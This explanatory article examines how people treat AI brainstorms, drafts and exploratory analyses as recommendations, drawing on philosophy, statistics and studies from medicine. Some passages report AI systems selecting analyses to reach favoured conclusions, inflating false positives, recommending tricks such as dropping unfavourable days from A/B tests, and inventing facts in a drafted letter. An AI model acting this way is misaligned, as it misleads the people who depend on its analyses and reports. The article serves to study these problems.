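# When AI brainstorms, drafts and exploratory analyses are relied on as advice

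## How does a brainstorm, draft or exploratory analysis differ from a recommendation?

Most people use large language models, programs that learn patterns from a vast body of text and write new text on request, through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They often ask for unfinished work, such as some ideas, a first version of a letter or a quick look through a spreadsheet. The reader still has to choose among the ideas, correct the letter and test whatever turned up in the spreadsheet. Sometimes the reader skips that work and acts as though an adviser had checked the output and recommended it. Researchers who study how people use computers treat this as overreliance. Philosophy of language and statistics also deal with it, as does law when someone is harmed.

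Suppose Graham, a 56-year-old bus driver, has felt dizzy on standing up for two weeks. He asks a chatbot for ten possible causes. He also asks it to draft a letter to his mortgage lender requesting a three-month break from payments, and to take a first look at what drives his spending, using a year of bank transactions and his shift rota. The list of causes begins with dehydration. The letter is courteous, but it attributes his difficulties to a cut in working hours that he never mentioned and that never happened. The spending analysis shows that he spends more on takeaway food in weeks of late shifts. Graham drinks more water, cancels his doctor's appointment, posts the letter and gives up the late shifts, which pay better, although the chatbot recommended none of these steps.

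### What the maker of each output vouches for

One way to tell these outputs apart is to ask what their maker would have to defend if somebody complained.

A brainstorm is a list of possibilities meant to be varied. Its maker claims that the items are relevant to the question and differ from one another, but not that each is sound, so a colleague who contributes a bad idea has done nothing wrong.

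A draft is a text meant to be corrected before anyone uses it. Whoever writes it is responsible for giving it a workable structure, and the person who will sign it is responsible for the facts. The cut in hours in Graham's letter is a harmless placeholder while the letter is a draft, but if he sends the letter without correcting it, he makes a false statement to his lender.

An exploratory analysis is a search through data for patterns worth testing. Its maker vouches for the arithmetic. Graham's takeaway bills really were higher in those weeks of that year, but the maker doesn't vouch that they will be higher next year or that the shifts have anything to do with it.

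Someone who makes a recommendation claims that a particular person should do a particular thing, and is prepared to defend that claim. This requires much more knowledge than offering a brainstorm, draft or exploratory analysis. To defend "Graham should give up late shifts", a speaker has to know what else Graham could do, what the shifts pay, and what he cares about.

Wording alone does not show whether an output is a brainstorm, a draft, an exploratory analysis or a recommendation. A doctor could give Graham the same ten lines as an ordered plan of what to rule out, and would then be responsible for the order and for anything missing.

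### Asserting, conjecturing and advising

Philosophers of language have studied this gap between words and their use since J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin separated the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker is doing by saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat.

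Force also varies in strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this variation by the challenges a speaker has to meet. Someone who asserts that Graham is dehydrated can be asked "How do you know that?" and must withdraw the claim if they have no adequate answer. Someone who conjectures it must give a reason but not a full justification, and someone who guesses need not give a reason at all. In each case the speaker is wrong if Graham is not dehydrated. An item in a brainstorm arguably carries even less commitment than a guess, because a person who lists ten rival causes has made no mistake when nine of them prove false.

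Advising is a different sort of act from hypothesising. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle classes stating, hypothesising and swearing as "representatives", which commit the speaker, in varying degrees, to the truth of something. He classes advising as a "directive", an attempt to get the hearer to do something. The two classes differ in what he calls direction of fit, which he illustrates with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes, and they end up with identical lists. If the detective then realises that the man took pork chops and not bacon, he can correct his list by crossing out a word. The shopper can't fix the mistake by editing his own list, because it was meant to guide what he bought. Graham received something like the detective's list, words meant to describe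 what might be happening in his body, and used it like the shopper's, as a set of things to do.

The boundary is less clear than Searle's classes suggest. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, points out that English speakers report advice in two ways. They can say that Ruth advised Mark *that* there are frogs on the cycle path, or that Laura advised Robin *to* take up running. Ruth gives Mark a fact and leaves him to work out its importance. A financial adviser can likewise spend a whole meeting on facts relevant to an investment without suggesting where to put the money, though whether the law would call that financial advice is a separate matter. So a bare list of facts can be advice of a kind, and a reader who takes it that way is not simply confused.

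Advice in either form depends on a connection to the other person's problem. On Habgood-Coote's account, the adviser treats that problem as if it were shared, starts from the other person's desires and goals, and leaves the decision with them. Advice is also open to argument in a way that orders are not. A parent can rely on authority to set a curfew under the house rules, but needs a reason to advise a teenager not to drink more than two beers, and ought to back down if the teenager shows that the reason is bad. The chatbot knew almost nothing about Graham's circumstances, so its list had no connection to them and gave no reasons for preferring dehydration. Habgood-Coote even allows for advising that consists only of questions, so asking Graham "Have you started any new medicine?" would have been closer to advice than listing ten causes.

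Philosophers dispute whether a language model can assert anything, let alone advise, mostly because they disagree about what asserting requires. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model with only its initial training on text fails the first condition, and that a model tuned for correctness may meet it but still cannot be sanctioned. They also consider that people can use a model to produce assertions on their own behalf. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* rejects passing responsibility to a chatbot's owners, on the ground that people cannot make sense of talking with a chatbot unless they attribute its utterances to the chatbot itself. The philosopher Neri Marsili takes a pluralist view, on which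 machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why intuitions conflict.

There is a more basic disagreement about whether an LLM's words mean anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that they do not, but grants that readers can still get true beliefs from them. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) hold that language needs little to be meaningful, and that chatbot output qualifies even if we do not assume that chatbots have intentions.

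We can say what went wrong for Graham without settling any of this. It matters only for one phrase in the definition of a recommendation, "which the speaker stands behind". A chatbot can easily produce the sentence "You should drink more water", but the developer (the company that makes the model), the deployer (the organisation that offers it to customers, patients or staff), or nobody might stand behind it.

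### Confidence, coverage and fit

The epistemic status of a statement is how well supported it is, what someone has checked, and what uses it is fit for. For a whole output, such as a list or a report, it helps to consider confidence, coverage and fit separately.

Confidence is how likely each sentence is to be true. Coverage is how much of the range of alternatives the output includes, and how its maker chose them. Fit is whether the output suits the reader's situation. Most familiar signals concern only confidence. The word "probably", for example, qualifies a single claim. Calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, also usually concerns individual answers.

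Suppose Graham's list gives dehydration, hot weather, a skipped meal, alcohol, getting up too fast, and five similar causes. Every line is true in that the cause can make a person dizzy, but all ten causes are mild. The list fails on coverage because it leaves out medicines, internal bleeding and heart rhythm disorders. It also fails on fit, because Graham started taking tablets for high blood pressure three weeks ago and did not think to mention it. The list is bad advice about what to do next, and adding "possibly" to each line would not improve it.

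A recent experiment shows the same failure in data analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four contested questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents were Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run its own programs. All the agents on a question had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. The only difference was a short paragraph assigning each agent a prior belief. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one of them.

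Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different and often opposite conclusions. The gap on immigration shrank but persisted after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration and welfare attitudes had no connection. Yet 137 of the 160 reports (86%) passed an AI review for major methodological errors, and in a sample of 40, a majority of the expert panel passed 31. The review may not have been very demanding, since the experts agreed with one another only modestly. The researchers also put the beliefs in the agents' standing instructions, which is a stronger influence than a user's passing remark about what they hope to find. Still, poor wording does not easily explain the result. The researchers compared only the 137 reports that had passed the AI review, and those were misleading because of the choice of one analysis out of a hundred.

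Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that another analysis path on the same data and question would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied it to an earlier study in which human teams had analysed the immigration data, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell within the most extreme 5% of the range. So people were already selecting among analyses before they had agents to help. Agents have made each analysis cheaper to run. One of these agent analyses took about fifteen minutes and cost $1.68.

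### Ten causes and twenty comparisons

A brainstorm differs from a recommendation in how likely each item is to be right. Suppose exactly one of the ten listed causes of Graham's dizziness is the true one. Their chances of being right then add up to 100%, so the average is 10%. Ranking the list does not change that average. If the top item has a 46% chance, the other nine share the remaining 54%, an average of 6% each. If the list has only a 70% chance of including the true cause, the average across all ten falls to 7%.

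As a brainstorm, though, a list of ten possible causes is a complete success if it includes the true one, even if the other nine would be wrong as diagnoses. A possible cause is easy to mistake for a diagnosis because the two sound so alike. It is true that dehydration can cause dizziness, but Graham acted on the claim that dehydration was causing his dizziness, which was unlikely to be true.

For the spending analysis the sum is a little longer. A test at the 5% level is one that reports a difference 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Say the chatbot compared late-shift weeks with early-shift weeks in 20 categories of spending, that the shifts in fact affect none of them, and that the comparisons are independent. Each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, about 36%, which leaves

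1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or a 64% chance of at least one false finding. On average there will be one (20 × 0.05). If the chatbot then returns the most striking pattern, Graham sees takeaway food and has no idea that nineteen other comparisons came up empty. Real spending categories are not independent, so 64% is an illustration and not an estimate for his bank account.

The usual remedy is a confirmatory analysis, which tests a pattern named in advance. Graham could write down "takeaway food, late shifts" today and look only at that category over the next six months. With only one comparison, the risk of a false finding would be 5%. Or he could keep the old data and require stronger evidence. Testing each of the 20 categories at the 0.25% level would lower the overall risk to about 4.9%. A positive result from either test wouldn't prove that the shifts cause the spending, but it would be a better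 reason to give up the money.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models report a nonexistent effect when they can try several analyses. The experiments were built from real databases, with a randomly assigned treatment whose true effect was zero. Eleven models, including versions of Google's Gemma 4, had ten rounds to revise their analysis after seeing the estimated effect, and could choose which analysis to report. They reported an effect in 11.1% of the experiments, compared with the nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The rate was 7.5% for their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results.

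That inflation is real but much smaller than the 40% that ten independent looks would give, probably because the ten looks overlapped heavily, each being another estimate of one effect from one set of outcomes. A search through twenty unrelated spending categories is closer to the independent case. He and colleagues also tested a rule for limiting the inflation. The data arrive in batches, and the agent has to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes, so what it learns can change only the analysis of later batches. Under that rule the rate was 6.8%.

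In a company, the pressure to find a favourable result tends to come from the person asking. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see different versions of a product. Some staff asked it whether their version came out significantly better in any seven-day period. In a number of sessions (the paper gives no rate), the agent recommended tricks such as dropping the readings from unfavourable days. Analysts' time once limited this kind of search, but each further look now takes seconds. Meta's team responded by auditing completed sessions against the rule that someone tracking down a fault may look anywhere in the data, but a decision to launch should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment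 began.

### Reliance, and what "right" means

Reliance means letting an AI output change what one decides or does. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish this behavior from trust, a state of mind that influences whether people intend to rely on an output but does not determine whether they do. For example, someone in a hurry may follow output they only half believe.

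Overreliance is acting on an AI output that is wrong or unfit for how it is used. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is correct. Appropriate reliance is following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so it occupies two cells of the table.

| | Output right for this use | Output wrong or unfit for this use |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

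Experimenters need to know what the person thought beforehand to fill in such a table. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts overreliance only when someone started with the right answer, received wrong advice and switched. If Graham had already thought dehydration was causing his dizziness, his agreement with the list would not be evidence that he relied on it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a stricter definition, in which appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This requirement matters because someone who follows every output of a system that is right nine times in ten will make the right choice nine times in ten without judging any of the advice.

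Underreliance can be more common than overreliance. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where human teams could consult two AI systems, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, though, the misled share rose above 10%. The questions had definite answers, which makes these errors easier to measure.

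Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. It is the tendency to favour what an automated system produces over one's own judgement or other evidence, and to stop looking once the system has produced something. Ibrahim and colleagues list it alongside complacency and the habit of handing mental work to a tool. Automation bias is a disposition, while overreliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other.

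Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the table is hard to apply to open-ended text. A model may argue for two options and recommend neither, or a reader may accept its argument but reject its conclusion, and it is then unclear whether the reader relied on the model. They suggest judging by outcomes, so that overreliance would mean relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. This works for tasks that have no correct answer, but outcomes depend partly on luck. Sound advice sometimes leads to a bad result, and Graham's dizziness might clear up by itself.

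For brainstorms, drafts and exploratory analyses, the table needs a different fix, which is to read "right" as "right for the use the person makes of it". Graham's ten causes would have belonged in the left-hand column if he had taken them to his doctor as questions, but he chose a treatment from them, which put the same text in the right-hand column. With the letter, his reliance varied from line to line, as he corrected the account number but left the cut in hours unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance on this kind of text by how much a person edits it before use, and by that measure Graham relied on the draft almost completely. Someone who had checked every line and found nothing to change would get the same result.

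## Why do people treat unfinished AI output as finished?

Graham corrected the account number in his letter to the mortgage lender but didn't remove the invented cut in hours. The letter was courteous and complete, and nothing on the page distinguished it from one that someone had already checked. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people stop working on text like this too early. Polish looks like a sign of care, the first version a person sees biases later judgement towards it, the source can seem authoritative, and checking may take more effort than it saves. The evidence for these explanations varies a lot in quality, and they can all affect the same person at once.

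### Polish as a sign of care

When people write a rough draft, they usually leave signs that it is unfinished, such as missing figures, half-finished sentences or a note saying "check this". They polish it later, often after going over the content again, so readers had some reason to treat good presentation as weak evidence of checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) discusses such cues as "mental proofs", a term from earlier work by Wojtowicz and DeDeo. When people cannot verify a claim directly, they look for signs that the speaker understands it and means it. A language model's first attempt is usually as fluent as its tenth, so its output looks polished whether or not anyone has checked it.

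The AI Fluency Index, published in February by Claude's developer, Anthropic (2026), gives some evidence on how people treat finished-looking output. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A Claude model, Sonnet 4, marked whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or asking for the reasoning behind an answer. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

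Users in those conversations were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the model's reasoning (3.1).

A general lack of effort doesn't explain this well. Across the whole sample, users who refined the output were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as users who accepted the first response. Yet people making artifacts questioned the reasoning less than others did, even though they refined more, by 9.7 points.

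Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. They may be doing tasks where appearance or function matters more than precision, such as designing a screen layout. Or they may be checking the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Checking elsewhere would seriously weaken the case for reading the figures as overtrust, because running a program is often a better check than asking a chatbot about it. The data are correlational, so they can't show which explanation is right. They also cover only people who had longer exchanges with one chatbot, many of them probably early adopters. The index is consistent with the idea that polish discourages checking, but it doesn't establish it.

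In an experiment by Welzel and Vincent, 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks, one of them with an AI suggestion. The suggestion for the analytical task was a complete answer, while the one for the creative task was a set of bullet points. People who saw the complete answer wrote text that overlapped with it more in vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment than the text of people who saw no suggestion. With the bullet points, only the overlap in sentiment rose clearly.

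More people said they had used the bullet points (22) than the complete answer (15). They seem to have taken direction from the outline and written the text themselves. An outline may be a safer form of help than a full draft, but the two formats were used for different tasks, so the task could also explain the difference. The researchers had also checked the suggestions for accuracy, so participants had no errors to copy.

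Better presentation can raise confidence without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

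### Anchoring on the first version

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to something seen early on, even when better information arrives later. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 289 people estimated a quantity. Some saw a high or low number, the anchor, before they read the background information, and others saw it afterwards. The researchers scored each estimate by its distance from the anchor, as a fraction of the distance between the anchor and the true value, so repeating the anchor scored 0. The average was 0.51 for people who saw the anchor first and 0.68 for people who saw it last, which means that estimates stayed closer to the anchor when people saw it first.

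That experiment didn't involve AI, but people often consult a chatbot in the same order. Graham read "dehydration" at the top of a list before he had thought about what had changed in his life that month. His letter to the lender worked in a similar way. If he had started with a blank page, he would have had to decide what reason to give, but the draft already contained one and he only had to leave it in.

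*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use a language model during a task that involved reading documents and writing an essay. When they had plenty of time, people who got the model late came closest to the essay performance of those who never had it. People who had it from the start tended to do worse, though this result was not firm. The proposed explanation is that working alone first let the late group build their own understanding of the material. Most people with early access used the model to summarise or clarify the documents rather than asking it to make the decision for them.

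The pattern reversed under time pressure, when having the model from the start helped. Advice to think before asking the model is therefore reasonable when people have plenty of time, but it may be bad when they are rushed.

### Cognitive surrender

People can also adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator.

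Their three experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 238 of them access to a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and the other 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident rationale. Those with access chose to consult the assistant on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8%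 of the wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available, giving correct answers | 71.0% |
| Assistant available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

Participants with the assistant were also more confident (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they were offered more wrong answers.

The 79.8% figure overstates the effect of the wrong advice, because many who followed it would have made the same mistake by themselves. The assistant's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone already got more than half the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles, but participants asked for it on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points where people did consult it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So out of 100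 consultations that returned a wrong answer, people followed about 80, and in roughly 27 of those, or a third, they would have answered correctly without the advice, which is still a large effect.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure cut accuracy on puzzles without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same pressure, regular users of the assistant got 71.3% of puzzles right when it answered correctly and 12.1% when it answered incorrectly.

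In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of 450 online participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it doesn't show which one helped. That matters outside the laboratory, where people often have a lot at stake but get no prompt feedback, as when Graham cancelled his doctor's appointment.

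Across the three experiments, people were more likely to resist wrong answers if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking, and less likely if they trusted AI more. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. The intelligence score did not predict who followed the assistant in the second experiment, so that link is less certain than the one with trust.

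Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave's puzzles lacked. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. In the last experiment, the researchers displayed the wrong answers without participants asking for them, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

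Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under those rules, answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants playing for money rated theirs at 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. The group with AI was therefore right to answer given its confidence, but that confidence was too high. Paying participants for accuracy did little to correct this, although it led them to ask for advice a little less often.

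### What a quiz can show about real decisions

Shaw and Nave decided at random which answers would be wrong, so they can show that the answers caused the change in accuracy. Their main comparison therefore avoids the usual objection to studies of chatbot users, that less careful people may use chatbots more.

Shaw and Nave's experiments can't show how often people are misled in daily life, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong, and the researchers made it wrong about half the time. Even so, the group with the assistant did better overall. They got 71.0% of answers right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Following a source that is usually right is often sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge, and participants in the first experiment had no warning that this one was unreliable. But a quiz counts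 every mistake equally, while a bus driver loses more by missing a drug side effect than he gains from a correct answer about hot weather.

Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments isolate the effect clearly but do not cover everything people do with AI in ordinary life. People making real decisions have time to ask someone else, can draw on experience of earlier mistakes, and work with different kinds of output. The assistant in these puzzles gave one definite answer, while Graham took the extra step of treating a list of possibilities as an answer. People who accept a wrong answer this readily seem likely to pick the first item on a list too, but neither set of experiments tested that.

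### Who the text seems to come from

If people rely on AI partly because they see it as a neutral authority, changing how they see it should change how much they rely on it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote short pieces, such as one about a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, while GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences. Before writing, some saw bar charts of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey.

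The researchers measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. On average, reliance was about 20% lower in the three groups that saw the charts than in the baseline group, which did not. Most of the reduction came from the group that saw the charts before answering any questions about their own values. These participants took 23.8% of their text from the AI, about a third less than the baseline group's 36.4%. The other two groups filled in the values survey first, and their reductions were not statistically significant.

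Even the significant result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test appears to have treated each person's two essays as independent observations. Nationality also made a bigger difference than the charts did. Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI, compared with 18% for Americans.

Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so participants were probably not just rejecting lines they disagreed with. Perhaps the charts reminded them that the text came from a particular source. Gao and colleagues did not examine whether participants dropped the worse suggestions and kept the better ones, so the result shows that participants relied on the AI less, but not that they relied on it more appropriately.

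A more direct test would show people the same ten causes of dizziness, change only the heading ("ideas", "draft" or "recommendation"), and ask whether they would still see a doctor. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published, which is surprising because adding a label is about the easiest change a developer could make. Without one, it is not known whether the word "draft" at the top of Graham's letter would have made him read it differently.

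### When checking pays

Not checking can also be a sensible decision. A check is worth its cost when

error rate × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose a mistake in the letter would cost Graham $2,000, and paying someone to check it would cost $20. He should pay for the check only if more than 1% of such letters (20 ÷ 2,000) contain a mistake like that.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives the same rule for readers of research papers, who can also ignore a paper. If a correct letter is worth $500 to Graham, he should ignore a source that is right less than 4% of the time (20 ÷ 500), check one that is right between 4% and 99% of the time, and trust one that is right more often than that.

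The rule has an awkward consequence as models improve. The table assumes that a check finds every mistake.

| Error rate | Expected loss without a check | Cheaper choice | Mistakes that get through per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | Check | 0 |
| 2% | $40 | Check | 0 |
| 0.5% | $10 | Don't check | 5 |
| 0.1% | $2 | Don't check | 1 |

When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, it is no longer rational to pay $20 to check each letter, because a mistake still costs $2,000 but the expected loss from not checking is only $10. The average user is better off, but five people in every thousand now lose $2,000, whereas nobody did when users checked their letters.

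Real checks miss some mistakes, which raises the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. A check that finds only half the mistakes prevents half the loss, so in Graham's case it is worthwhile only above an error rate of 2%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults, so output can become harder to verify as it becomes more accurate. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Clinicians, too, miss errors in AI drafts.

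Some mistakes also take more effort to find than others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) notes that early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper checks require redoing the work or consulting an expert. Graham could confirm in a minute that dehydration causes dizziness. He could have discovered that the list left out his blood pressure tablets only by knowing which medicines cause dizziness or by keeping his appointment. A reader trying to save effort is therefore least likely to look for omissions. Explanations and links to sources can make some checks easier, but mainly checks of what is already on the page.

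Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the user decide how long to check, and not just whether to. In the main example, finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average if there is one, fixing it takes 10, and a mistake that gets through costs 600. The user should then stop checking once the error rate falls below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time is

5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes

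which comes to about 12 minutes for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes for one that is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases 0.85% of the drafts go out with a mistake in them. The user has spent the whole improvement on shorter checks, so a better model makes the work faster but no cleaner until it is good enough not to check at all.

This is a model of an ideal worker, and Lijo has no data on people. There is some evidence that people do respond to how much effort checking takes. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarised by Welzel and Vincent, people relied less on wrong AI advice when checking it was easier than doing the task themselves.

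The rule also depends on the error rate, which people have to guess. A polished letter or a confident tone can lower their guess without changing the rate. In Lijo's example, someone who believes the model is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra mistakes are counted. Someone who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

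Learning a model's true error rate is expensive. To be 95% confident that it is below Graham's 1% threshold, someone would have to check 299 letters of the same kind and find no errors. At $20 per letter, that costs $5,980. Someone writing one letter to a mortgage lender won't spend that much to avoid a single $20 check, though a bank or a hospital might.

The person who decides whether to check may not be the person who pays for a mistake. If $1,800 of the $2,000 loss falls on someone else, Graham has no financial reason to check unless the error rate reaches 10%.

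## How often are AI drafts and answers acted on unchecked in medicine?

Researchers in medicine can compare a reply or a diagnosis with what a competent doctor would have said, so they can find mistakes that would go unnoticed in most office work. But nobody has measured the overall rate at which people act on unchecked AI output. Studies measure parts of it, mainly how often models make mistakes and how often people accept them. If a model drafts a message with the wrong dose and a nurse corrects it, the model has made an error, but it leads to overreliance only if somebody sends the message or follows it.

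### How a drafted reply reaches a patient

Suppose Graham had sent his question about dizziness to his doctor through a patient portal, the secure website or app that nearly 90% of US health systems now offer. Portal messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and several large health systems have since begun using language models to draft replies, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

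*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI drafted replies to patients at Stanford in July and August 2023. Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's health-record software, passed each eligible message to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which classed it as general, results, medications or paperwork. A stronger model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using instructions for that category, the message, the last clinic note, and facts from the record such as the patient's age and allergies. The clinician saw the draft beside the message, with one button to start with the draft and another to start with a blank reply.

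This arrangement has two advantages over Graham's chatbot. His clinic note would probably have listed the new blood pressure tablets, and a clinician has a duty to review the draft before it reaches the patient.

Patients can't easily tell whether that review took place. At UC San Diego, replies carried a default line saying that the doctor had reviewed and edited the message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the draft already includes this line before the doctor has changed anything. A doctor who sent that draft unchanged would be falsely telling the patient that it had been edited.

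### The errors that physicians missed

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well clinicians review AI-drafted replies to patients. The participants were 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulated portal, they edited and "sent" replies to 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors.

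Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Thirteen to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five caught the problem in the child's case. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

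Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and still left the error in. Those physicians would look more careful than they were if reliance were measured by how much a person edits, as Ibrahim and colleagues propose. They may have improved the tone or shortened the reply without asking whether its advice was right.

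In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

This is documented overreliance in the sense that physicians sent drafts that were wrong. But no group of physicians wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis without a draft. The typo and the outdated vaccine advice are different because the drafts introduced those mistakes. The study was also small and involved no real patients, and more than a fifth of its drafts were deliberately faulty. It shows that review by a doctor can fail badly, but not how often it fails in a clinic.

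### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

Clinic staff have mostly ignored AI-drafted replies to patient messages. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, report that staff in nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of the 21,323 replies that GPT-4 drafted. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, found similarly low use in ten months of computer logs in New York. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found much higher use of GPT-4 drafts at a Dutch hospital, where the software did not let clinicians send a draft straight to the patient.

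| Pilot | Period | Staff | How often they started from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Garcia and colleagues) | July–August 2023 | 162 | 20%, averaged over clinicians |
| Colorado (English and colleagues) | September 2023–March 2024 | 166 | 12% of all drafts |
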